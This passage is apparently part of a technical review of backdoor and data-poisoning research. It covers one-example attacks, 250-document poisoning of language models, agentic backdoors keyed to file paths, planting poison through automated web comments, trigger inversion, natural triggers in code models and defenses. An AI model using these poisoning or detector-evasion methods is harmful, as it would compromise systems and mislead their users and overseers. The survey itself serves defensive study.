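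The theorems also assume that the poisoned examples are mislabeled. Manoj and Blum note that their kind of statistical argument doesn't explain why deep networks do well on new data, so their results don't automatically apply to those networks.

### One poisoned example

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in these models. Earlier proofs for a single example had assumed an attacker who knew the exact training data or its exact distribution. Their attacker needs only general facts, such as the size of the dataset, the training method and the maximum length (norm) of an input vector.

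The attacker picks a random direction in the space of inputs. When there are many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every clean example, so the clean data have little influence on the model along it. The attacker then adds one long example in that direction, with the target label. For a linear classifier, the attack works with high probability if the length $\ell$ of the example satisfies

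$$\ell > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $R$ is the maximum length of a clean example, and $\tau$ limits how closely any clean example lines up with the chosen direction. $C$ sets how heavily training penalizes errors relative to large weights. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned example to any input.

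This corresponds to the second row of the table, where one large trigger replaced ten small ones. If the attacker knows a direction that is absent from the clean data, $\tau$ is 0 and the condition becomes $\ell > 1/\sqrt{C}$, whatever the size of the dataset. Otherwise the required length grows with $n$, which makes the single poisoned example more conspicuous. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels and a random direction, the formula requires an example more than a hundred times as long as the longest clean image.

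In practice, much shorter examples worked. Peinemann and colleagues tested their attack on seven datasets, including images, spam emails and medical measurements, and against classifiers it succeeded on every test input. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the clean images, but the trigger at test time was about four times as long as the longest clean image. A pattern that large probably wouldn't fit within the normal range of pixel values. The researchers did not study whether a defender could detect the attack.

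A 2026 revision of the paper also covers networks with several layers, but under stricter conditions. The layers must be very wide, training must keep the weights close to their random starting values, and the attacker must know how sharply the trained network's output can change near the poisoned example. Many networks that developers train in practice don't meet these conditions.

### 250 documents

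Earlier research on language models usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would eventually have to produce an impractical amount of poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacker needs a fixed share.

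The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

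They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 documents, it rose by more than 200 for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues saw the same dependence on the number of examples when they fine-tuned finished models, meaning that they trained them further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The curve that they fitted to the results is

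$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

The number depends on the training method. One factor is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker needed 20 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80% at the highest learning rate, and 90 at one-sixteenth of that rate. A model also needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell in the same training step, perhaps because it had fewer separate steps in which to learn the rule.

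Further training can also weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more durable backdoor. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests that mentioned a file path containing "anthropic". The smallest did so for 13.1%, although it had seen the same amount of poisoned text.

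That attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the attack's success rate on the largest model stayed above zero. That is a much weaker result than Souly and colleagues got from a similar amount of text, which reliably made models produce gibberish, so 250 documents may not be enough for every behavior.

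The type of clean data can also change the result. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies fine-tuning with 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. According to its subtitle, dilution can strengthen the effect of poison. In one test, mixing general instructions into the clean number sequences made a model answer in German less often. When instructions replaced all the number sequences, the model never answered in German.

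An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final data. To place 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to post on roughly 100,000 to 1 million pages, which is feasible with automated commenting, according to the paper.

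### Rare and common correlations

All these results concern features that are absent or nearly absent from the clean data. The backgrounds in Waterbirds and the gender of the people in CelebA are different, because they are present in every image. The results therefore don't show how few examples would teach a model one of these common shortcuts. Memorization capacity doesn't describe these shortcuts either, since it concerns inputs that ordinary data practically never contain.

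The one-weight example can show what changes. Suppose that $m$ clean examples also contain the trigger, and that the rest of the model already fits their labels exactly. Any use of the trigger now causes errors on them, and the best weight becomes

$$w = \frac{ksr}{(k + m)s^2 + \lambda}$$

With $k = 10$, $m = 10$, $s = 1$, $r = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, $ws$ falls from 1.82 to 0.95, and the answer no longer flips. When both groups are large, $ws$ is close to $rk/(k + m)$, so the outcome depends on the share of examples that support the rule and very little on how many there are.

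This is closer to Waterbirds, where 95% of the images support the background rule. Adding more waterbirds on land would weaken the shortcut, but making the dataset ten times as large with the same proportions would do little. Extra clean data don't help against a rare trigger unless they contain it.

The same calculation may apply to an attacker who chooses a natural trigger, such as a hat. With these values of $r$, $s$ and $\lambda$, the answer flips only if $k$ is greater than $m + 1$. If 5,000 clean pictures of other classes already include hats, the attacker needs more than 5,000 poisoned pictures. A trigger that blends in with ordinary data can therefore take more poisoned examples to teach, though it can also be harder to detect.

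## Do models trained on clean data have backdoors too?

An attacker who finds a pattern that already fools a clean model doesn't need to poison any data. The yellow circle that makes ImageNet models predict "tennis ball" is one. Researchers have found hundreds of others, in models that process movie reviews and program code as well as in image classifiers. But most came from automated searches of trained models, and such searches can find patterns that resemble nothing in the training data. A trigger that works on a clean model therefore doesn't always reflect a correlation in the training data, as the Waterbirds shortcut does.

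### Searching a model for a trigger

Trigger inversion means searching a trained model for a pattern that pushes many inputs to one output. It suits people who have a model and some clean test images but can't see the training data. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, describe the unknown trigger with two grids the size of the image. The mask $M$ is 1 wherever the trigger covers the image and 0 everywhere else, and the pattern $\Delta$ gives the trigger's colors. An image $x$ with the trigger added is

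$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot \Delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The search leaves the model's parameters alone and adjusts $M$ and $\Delta$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x'),\, y_t)\big] + \lambda R(M)$$

The first term is the same loss as in training, except that the suspected target $y_t$ replaces the correct label. It is low when the model outputs $y_t for most images with the pattern. $R(M)$ is a penalty that grows with the size of the trigger, and $\lambda$ here sets its weight. Without this penalty, the search could succeed by covering each image with a picture of the target class.

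The defender doesn't know the target class, so they have to run the search once for every class. On the poisoned digits, the search for 7 should find something like the white square, which is only a few pixels wide. The trigger for 3 would probably have to be a good part of a 3 drawn over each image. A detector can compare the trigger sizes and flag a class whose trigger is unusually small.

Guo and colleagues point out that the search returns a pattern for any class of any model, clean or not. The loss of a deep network has many local minima, where no small adjustment lowers the loss, and the search stops at one of them. The detector then counts the pattern as a trigger if it is small and effective enough, and some clean models have patterns that meet both criteria.

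### Natural versions of known attacks

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models that other people had trained on clean data and published online. Forty classified images, 14 classified text, and two analyzed compiled software. They looked for natural versions of the patterns used in 20 published backdoor attacks, counting a pattern only if it was no larger than the planted version. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65 of these, all simple patches.

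A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet classifier output the target class for 93.8% of 50,000 test images. The planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a sentiment classifier's label from positive to negative on 90% of test reviews.

The total of 315 depends on a broad definition. Tao and colleagues count any fixed transformation that sends most inputs to the target class even though a person would still see the original class. On 20 CIFAR-10 models, composite patterns, which replace half of an image with part of an image from another class, succeeded 99.95% of the time. A picture that is half airplane arguably does show an airplane, so this result is weak evidence of hidden rules. Slightly warping the whole image, which a person would barely notice, succeeded only 31.5% of the time.

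These natural patterns cause false alarms in searches for planted backdoors. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean model that classified synthetic traffic signs. Two of its classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the center. A search for a pattern that turned one class into the other found a small patch resembling the second class's symbol, and two scanners reported a backdoor.

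The EX-RAY method checks whether a trigger consists of features that already separate the two classes. It looks for the smallest set of internal features for which swapping the values between images of the two classes also swaps the model's answers. It then does the same with images of the first class before and after adding the trigger. If the two sets overlap enough, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural. The sets overlapped heavily for the blue octagons but very little for a planted polygon.

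In tests, EX-RAY removed 78–100% of one scanner's false alarms, while false negatives rose by 0–30%. With polygon triggers, false alarms fell from 218 to 19 among 552 clean models, but detections also fell, from 254 to 198 among 276 poisoned models. An attacker might also exploit the filter's rule by building a trigger from the target class's own features.

### The TrojAI experiments

The traffic-sign models came from the US government's TrojAI program, where teams competed to sort clean models from poisoned ones. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), contains three studies of natural vulnerabilities in conventional networks and one study of language models.

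In the first study, analysts took the best detector from each team and listed the clean models that at most half of these detectors classified correctly. Over twelve rounds, this produced 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The analysts then compared the candidates with 10,000 random groups of models from the same round to see what set them apart. In one round, the candidates had undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. In another, half of them came from just one of the eleven available datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews.

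Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no trouble. The analysts also didn't establish that any candidate contained a natural trigger. Detectors can misfire for simpler reasons. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a detector that examines a model's parameters, and it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the parameter changes to a common size eliminated the false alarms.

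In the second study, the analysts searched directly for patches that could fool traffic-sign classifiers. They used three patch sizes, placed each patch either on the sign or in the background, and repeated every search from five random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of it, similar to the triggers the organizers had planted in the poisoned models. Large patches worked well on both clean and poisoned models, probably because the model classified the patch as if it were the main sign. Small background patches typically succeeded less than 20% of the time.

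Small patches on the sign sometimes reached success rates above 80%, but only in poisoned models. Many of these searches had found the planted backdoor. When the starting class had a planted trigger, 73% of the highly successful patches led to the attacker's target. No small patch on the sign exceeded 80% unless it overlapped with a planted backdoor, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Plain black or random patches had no effect in the background, and optimized patches worked best at every size and position.

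Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are in effect a different class of attack, and that natural vulnerabilities probably didn't distort the competition's scores. In their executive summary, however, they make the stronger claim that natural trojans can potentially be exploited just like planted ones. The patch results only partly support this claim, though a weaker trigger can still do damage. The experiment's main purpose was to explain false alarms, but it was poorly suited to that because only one of the 108 clean models in that round had fooled at least half of the detectors. An optimized patch also shows only that a model is vulnerable, not that the vulnerability came from a correlation in the data.

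The third study comes closest to accidental shortcuts. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier that learns to associate sports fields with schools, so building a soccer field on a military base could keep the classifier from recognizing the base. To look for real cases, the analysts trained a network on more than a million satellite images in about 60 classes, and it reached 67% accuracy. They checked whether its error rate on each class depended on the hour, the month, the cloud cover or the map zone.

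For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at all other times by 14.3 standard errors. That gap is far too large to be chance, even though the analysts had picked the most extreme of nearly 300 time windows. But this figure depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Error rates of 30% and 20% would differ by about 14 standard errors with 7,500 images in each group, but by only 4.5 with 750.

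An attacker can't paste an hour of the day onto an image. The score also counts errors of any kind, not only errors toward one target. The analysis assumes that the attributes are independent of one another, which is doubtful for hour and map zone because a satellite's path affects when it photographs a place. A proposed comparison of these scores with the detectors' false alarms was left for later work.

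The language-model study discusses natural trojans but measures only planted triggers. In one experiment, a version of Llama-2 refused to help rob a bank until the user added the planted word "CalatheaOrnata". The study then measured attention, the weight that a language model gives to each earlier word as it processes text. The trigger received a lot of attention, partly because the model splits the word into seven pieces and the study added up the attention to all of them. A second experiment compared a clean Gemma-2 model with two poisoned ones, using five prompts for each trigger. Each poisoned model gave more attention to its own trigger than the other two models did.

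Even planted triggers are hard to find in language models. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reviewed earlier trigger-inversion methods for these models and found that none had been shown to recover the actual planted trigger. A phrase that these methods find in a clean language model would therefore be weak evidence of a natural backdoor.

### Names that fool code models

*Securing Code Understanding* applies trigger inversion to models that read program code. The method searches for a sequence of tokens that can be used as a variable or function name, rather than for a patch. Renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what a program does, so it shouldn't change the model's answer.

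The researchers trained CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on four tasks: defect detection (deciding whether a piece of C code contains a vulnerability), code search (ranking pieces of code by how well they match a query), code summarization and code repair. They used twelve targets across the four tasks, such as changing "open" to "close" in a summary, which gave 36 scenarios for the three models. Two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, added eight more on summarization, for a total of 44.

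| Average result with the natural trigger | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection: success rate | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Summarization: success rate | 5.8% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Repair: success rate | 5.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Code search: position in the ranking (lower is stronger) | 27.2% | 28.1% | 26.5% |

StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder averaged 5.4% and 7.1%. Both versions have just over a billion parameters, far fewer than current coding models. The researchers also tried GPT-3.5, whose parameters they couldn't inspect. They trained a small model to imitate its summaries, searched the imitation for triggers, and tested the results on GPT-3.5. One trigger worked 12% of the time, two others failed, and a fourth had already failed on the imitation.

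An attack could be as simple as changing one name in the code. Renaming one variable to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT classify vulnerable code as safe. In code search, renaming `path` to `filename` moved a snippet with a hard-coded, password-like key from sixth to second place for the query "Read credentials from file".

Planted triggers were much stronger. When the researchers poisoned three defect-detection models with two published attacks, success rates came close to 100% on all of them. They also measured how far each kind of trigger moved CodeBERT's internal representation of 1,000 pieces of code.

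| Average distance moved | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger, poisoned model | 0.34 | 1.08 | 6.66 | 7.82 |
| Natural trigger, clean model | 0.97 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2.82 |

In the later layers, code with the planted trigger formed its own cluster, while code with the natural trigger stayed mixed in with ordinary code. The researchers conclude that natural triggers are harder to detect from a model's internal representations. Part of the difference may arise because the planted trigger changed nearly every answer and the natural trigger changed only a minority, and changing more answers requires a larger shift in the final representations. In the first seven layers, the natural trigger caused a larger shift than the planted one.

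### Learned features or products of the search?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a fixed change, computed by a search, that makes a model misclassify many inputs. It need not correspond to anything in the training data. Tao and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from these perturbations mainly by form, since the perturbations are usually faint pixel changes with no particular target. Under their definition, a pattern with no basis in the data can still be a natural backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* distinguishes them by origin, reserving "natural backdoor" for features that a model learned from biased data. The search used in both papers can return any pattern that causes misclassification, so its results can't establish where the pattern came from.

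Some evidence does suggest that these weaknesses come from the data. Tao and colleagues built patterns on three CIFAR-10 networks, and most of these patterns succeeded more than 70% of the time on networks with other architectures trained on the same images. In the code study, triggers transferred best between models trained on the same dataset. When the researchers retrained CodeBERT's defect detector, changing one of seven settings at a time, the trigger's success rate stayed around 40%, so the weakness evidently didn't depend on the details of one training run. But networks trained on the same data may also share weaknesses to adversarial perturbations, so transfer alone doesn't show that a pattern exploits a shortcut.

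For a more direct test, the researchers looked for tokens with an unusually strong link to the target label, using a z-score like the one in He and colleagues' defense. All six triggers they examined, from code search and summarization, contained at least one such token. They then deleted tokens from the triggers one at a time. Removing `filename` from `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` weakened the trigger, moving the average search position from 31.0% to 40.9%, while removing tokens without a strong link generally made little difference. They interpret this as evidence that the strongly linked tokens cause the effect.

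The model may simply be treating the triggers as descriptive variable names. The trigger that puts "read" in summaries is `portion_Answer_Read_Read_READ`, and the one for "write" ends in `Write_Write_Write`. A variable name is a reasonable clue to what a function does, so a model that uses it has not necessarily learned a false rule. Like the yellow circle, these names may be relevant evidence that the model weighs too heavily. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between a legitimate feature and a natural backdoor isn't always clear.

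The biased tokens also had little effect on their own. When used together as triggers, the five tokens with the strongest links performed only slightly better than five random tokens. In Waterbirds, by contrast, changing the background alone often changes the answer. If a code model had learned that `filename` means a match, that word alone should have a substantial effect.

A further search is evidence against the idea that the model has only a few specific shortcuts. The researchers developed a scanner, ScanNBT, that restarts whenever it stops improving and excludes the tokens it has already used. On CodeBERT's defect detector, its triggers succeeded slightly more often on average than the original tool's (22.0% against 20.9%), although they had few tokens in common. A model may be fragile in general if many unrelated names can fool it.

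Defect detection had the highest success rates, but neither the biased-token analysis nor the comparison with random tokens included it. Its three classifiers were also poor, with accuracies of 61.3%, 60.4% and 65.6% on a question with two possible answers. Many of their answers were probably close to the dividing line, where almost any change might flip them. A test with random variable names would have shown how much of UniXcoder's 68.1% success rate was due to the specific trigger. One piece of the CodeBERT trigger, "Choice", doesn't occur in the dataset, so the model can't have learned from that data to link the word with safe code.

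A more decisive experiment would remove the suspected correlation from the training data, train a new model, and check whether the trigger still worked. The code study varied the training settings but did not run this test. It provides strong evidence that some names can change a clean model's answers, but much weaker evidence that dataset bias is the reason.

### Defenses against natural triggers

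The same study tested five backdoor defenses. Activation Clustering and KillBadCode remove suspicious examples before training, and DeCE changes the training loss so that the model fits triggers less closely. CodePurify looks for triggers in the input and removes them. Unlearning trains the finished model on examples that break the link between a known trigger and its target. The table gives the success rate of natural triggers in defect detection. Its last column counts how many of the twelve combinations of task and model improved with each defense.

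| Defense | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder | Combinations improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% | – |
| Activation Clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% | 8 of 12 |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% | 9 of 12 |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% | 6 of 12 |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 12 of 12 |

Unlearning was the only defense that helped in every case, and it reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. CodePurify helped in nearly as many cases but left much more of the effect in place. Two of the defenses work by removing poisoned examples, which a clean dataset doesn't have.

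Unlearning also had an advantage in this test, because the researchers used triggers from the same search to repair the models and to evaluate them. They acknowledge that a trigger the search missed could remain almost as effective as before. This is a serious limitation because ScanNBT kept finding new triggers after excluding old ones, so a developer who unlearns ten names may leave many others that work.

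Earlier work reached a similar result with images. Tao and colleagues found that pruning neurons with low activity, a common treatment for planted backdoors, hardly affected natural ones. Retraining a network against natural patches cut the patches' success rate from 95.0% to 26.9% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, but composite patterns still worked every time. Researchers disagree about which kind of backdoor is easier to remove. Guo and colleagues excluded natural backdoors from their detector's scope partly because, according to earlier research, defensive training removes most of them but not planted ones. In the *EX-RAY* experiments, Liu and colleagues found planted backdoors easier to mitigate.

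### Planted triggers in ordinary circuits

Evidence from language models complicates the code study's suggestion that planted triggers, unlike natural ones, leave a visible mark inside a model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied three models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during the initial training. A particular sequence of three Latin words makes each model switch from English to French, and another sequence makes it switch to German.

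Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the trigger works through separate components or through those that normally determine the output language. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. For each head, they ran the model on an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger, but replaced that head's output with its average output after the real trigger. If a French next word became more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They then repeated the test without a trigger, using French and English passages to find the heads that normally carry information about the language.

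They compared the ten most important heads from each test with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both lists by the number in either list:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Across the models and the two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists of ten had three to six heads in common. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, whether it followed the trigger or ordinary German. For French, disabling them had no significant effect in the two larger models, perhaps because French made up so much of the training data that it was almost a default.

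The overlap is partial, since at least four of the ten trigger heads in each list were not among the top language heads. Information about the trigger also formed within the first quarter of the layers, so the models may still use separate mechanisms to recognize the Latin words. These models already switch languages, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful behavior would also use existing circuits or need new ones.

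If a trigger works largely through ordinary language heads, much of its internal activity may look normal, and a detector that searches for outliers could miss it. EX-RAY treats a trigger as natural when it uses the features that ordinarily separate two outputs. The planted Latin words partly do this for French and English, so if someone adapted EX-RAY's rule to language models, it could mistake them for a natural trigger.

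A head's activity can still be unusual for the input. French heads are normally active on French text, so strong activity after an English passage would be a warning sign. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring heads with known functions for such signs. They caution against disabling those heads, because the model also needs them for ordinary French and German.

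## Do data-quality checks already miss natural shortcuts?

Several well-known shortcuts got past careful data-quality checks, because a dataset can contain a shortcut without having any of the defects these checks look for. The same reasoning applies to planted triggers only if the poisoning is clean-label.

### What the checks measure

The main international standard for data quality in machine learning is the ISO/IEC 5259 series. Its second part, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC, 2024), lists the characteristics of a good dataset and ways to measure them. These characteristics include accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness (whether the data are recent enough), balance, diversity, relevance, representativeness and similarity. The European standards body CEN approved the European edition (2025) without changing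 the text.

*Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) distinguishes between syntactic and semantic accuracy. In the digits example, the label "7" is syntactically accurate because 7 is one of the allowed labels. It is semantically accurate only if the image shows a 7.

Most of the measures are simple ratios:

$$X = \frac{A}{B}$$

$B$ is the number of elements that should meet some requirement, and $A$ is the number that do. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* that the standards often don't specify how to decide whether an element meets the requirement. They wrote software for 20 of the measures and tested it on a hospital dataset with 1,000 rows. The software learned what normal values look like from four-fifths of the rows, and the researchers then added errors to the remaining fifth. The table shows how four of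 the scores changed when half the values in each affected column were wrong or missing.

| Measure | Missing values | Typos | Swapped values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value completeness | −0.493 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Syntactic accuracy | +0.001 | −0.488 | −0.004 |
| Semantic accuracy | −0.006 | −0.475 | −0.567 |
| Semantic consistency | 0.000 | −0.509 | −0.887 |

A swap replaces a value with another value from the same column. Dirty-label poisoning does this to the label column, for example by labeling a 3 as a 7, which is still an allowed label. The syntactic measure barely reacts to swaps because it only checks whether a value is allowed. The semantic accuracy measure uses a language model to judge whether each value is true, given the rest of the row. It reacted strongly to swaps, but its drop of more than 0.5 means it also flagged some correct values. The consistency measure looks for rules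 that connect two columns, such as each city belonging to one state. Most image datasets have no such rule for the label.

These tests used far more errors than an attacker needs. If 50 labels out of 50,000 are wrong, even a perfect measure of label accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999. A developer who accepts any dataset above 0.99 would accept this one.

All of these measures count things that the dataset records explicitly, such as cells, rows and columns. An image dataset usually has one row per image, with columns for the file name, the label and perhaps the size or source. A watermark is part of the pixels and has no column, so the ordinary ratios can't count it. The standard includes some measures for images, such as brightness, resolution and the number of images in each category, but a small watermark hardly affects them. Jung and colleagues class representativeness as a measure that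 can't be automated, because an expert has to judge what the data ought to represent.

### Data quality and poisoning in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers data quality in Article 10 and poisoning in Article 15. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, such as hiring software and AI built into medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as it stood on July 27, 2026. Training, validation and test data must suit the system's purpose, be representative enough for it, and have as few errors and gaps as possible. Developers must also consider the data's origin, labeling and cleaning. They must look for biases, but only those likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. This bias requirement could well cover a diagnostic model that relies on hospital markers, but probably not a model that recognizes cartons by a watermark,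 unless its mistakes put someone at risk.

The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* covers cybersecurity and mentions poisoning by name. Technical safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The fourth paragraph covers robustness, meaning resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), the robustness paragraph covers problems with unintentional causes, while the cybersecurity paragraph covers deliberate attacks. The wording is stricter for accidents, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks, perhaps because developers have more control over their own mistakes than over other people's attacks. Nolte and colleagues call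 the split artificial because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both intentional and unintentional threats.

Dividing data problems into deliberate and accidental ones doesn't match what a check can find. On a plain reading, a wrong label is an error under Article 10 whoever put it there, so a developer who reviews labels to comply might discover a dirty-label attack. A correctly labeled picture of a cat in a pasted hat has no label error. If a team treats data quality and security as separate jobs, the people reviewing labels may correct a few wrong ones without asking whether they share a pattern.

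Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The original date was August 2, 2026, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the Act, postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

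The Omnibus left the wording of Article 15 alone, but it will also let products meet the article's cybersecurity requirements by meeting certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Developers may process such data when it is strictly necessary and no other data would do. This could help when a dataset doesn't record people's ethnicity, but only if developers already suspect that feature.

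A planned European standard, prEN 18284, is meant to give more detail on dataset quality. According to the *Artificial Intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, it will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. A dataset with a shortcut can have correct and complete records, so whether the standard helps catch shortcuts will depend largely on how it handles representativeness and relevance.

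### Shortcuts in carefully labeled data

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text naming the photographer or website. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that one classifier was using this text to recognize horses. It stopped answering "horse" when they removed the tag from a horse picture, and it answered "horse" when they added the tag to a picture of a car.

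The problem didn't show up in the test score because the test images had the same tags. The researchers found it with heat maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. They sorted the heat maps for the horse class into groups with similar patterns, some centered on a horse and rider and others on the corner with the tag. Nobody has to suspect the tag beforehand for this method to work, but a person still has to look at the groups and decide that the tag is irrelevant.

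ImageNet has a similar problem. Several people voted on whether each photograph showed the intended object, but many pictures in the "carton" class also have a watermark in Chinese characters. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, added a similar watermark to every validation image. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell by about 27 percentage points overall but rose by about 40 points on cartons. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the rise on cartons amounts to about 20 pictures. We would expect both changes if the network treats the watermark as evidence of a carton.

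Other ImageNet shortcuts are objects in the scene. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues split the activations just before a network's output into a few main components for each class. People then looked at the training images with the highest value for each component. A component was suspicious if these images shared something besides the object itself. This showed that networks associated bird feeders with hummingbirds and graffiti with freight cars. The researchers built a test set of 100 such features, with 75 images for each that showed the feature without the object.

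The chest X-ray classifier from the opening section is the clearest quantified example. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The pneumonia rate was 1.2% in the NIH collection and 34.2% in the Mount Sinai collection. A network could identify which collection an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

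The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients only by where the X-ray was taken gave 0.861. The classifier reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two original sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

In this case, a simple check could have warned the developers. They knew where each X-ray came from, so they could have added a column for the source and compared pneumonia rates. The rate was almost 30 times higher at one source, which doesn't prove that a model will use the source but is a good reason to test whether it does. Ordinary completeness and accuracy checks don't make this comparison because they look at each value separately.

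Data-quality checks can miss a shortcut, however, even when the dataset has a column for it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites models that predicted the quality of sheet-metal products from sensor data. They relied on production speed, which was irrelevant, instead of the forces applied to the metal. The speed was presumably recorded accurately in every row, and only someone who understood the manufacturing process could tell that it should not matter.

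Newer research shows that the problem remains. Mandal and colleagues found the ImageNet patterns in 2026, after researchers had studied the dataset for well over a decade. Shortcuts in language data can be harder to see than a watermark.

### Grammar linked to subject matter

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models use a question's grammar as a clue to its subject. They describe grammar by syntactic templates, which are common sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions with this template are about geography, a model might learn to give a geographical answer whenever it sees the template, even if the words mean something else.

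They call a template $\tau$ spuriously predictive of a subject area $d$ when it is much more common there than in the dataset as a whole:

$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau)$$

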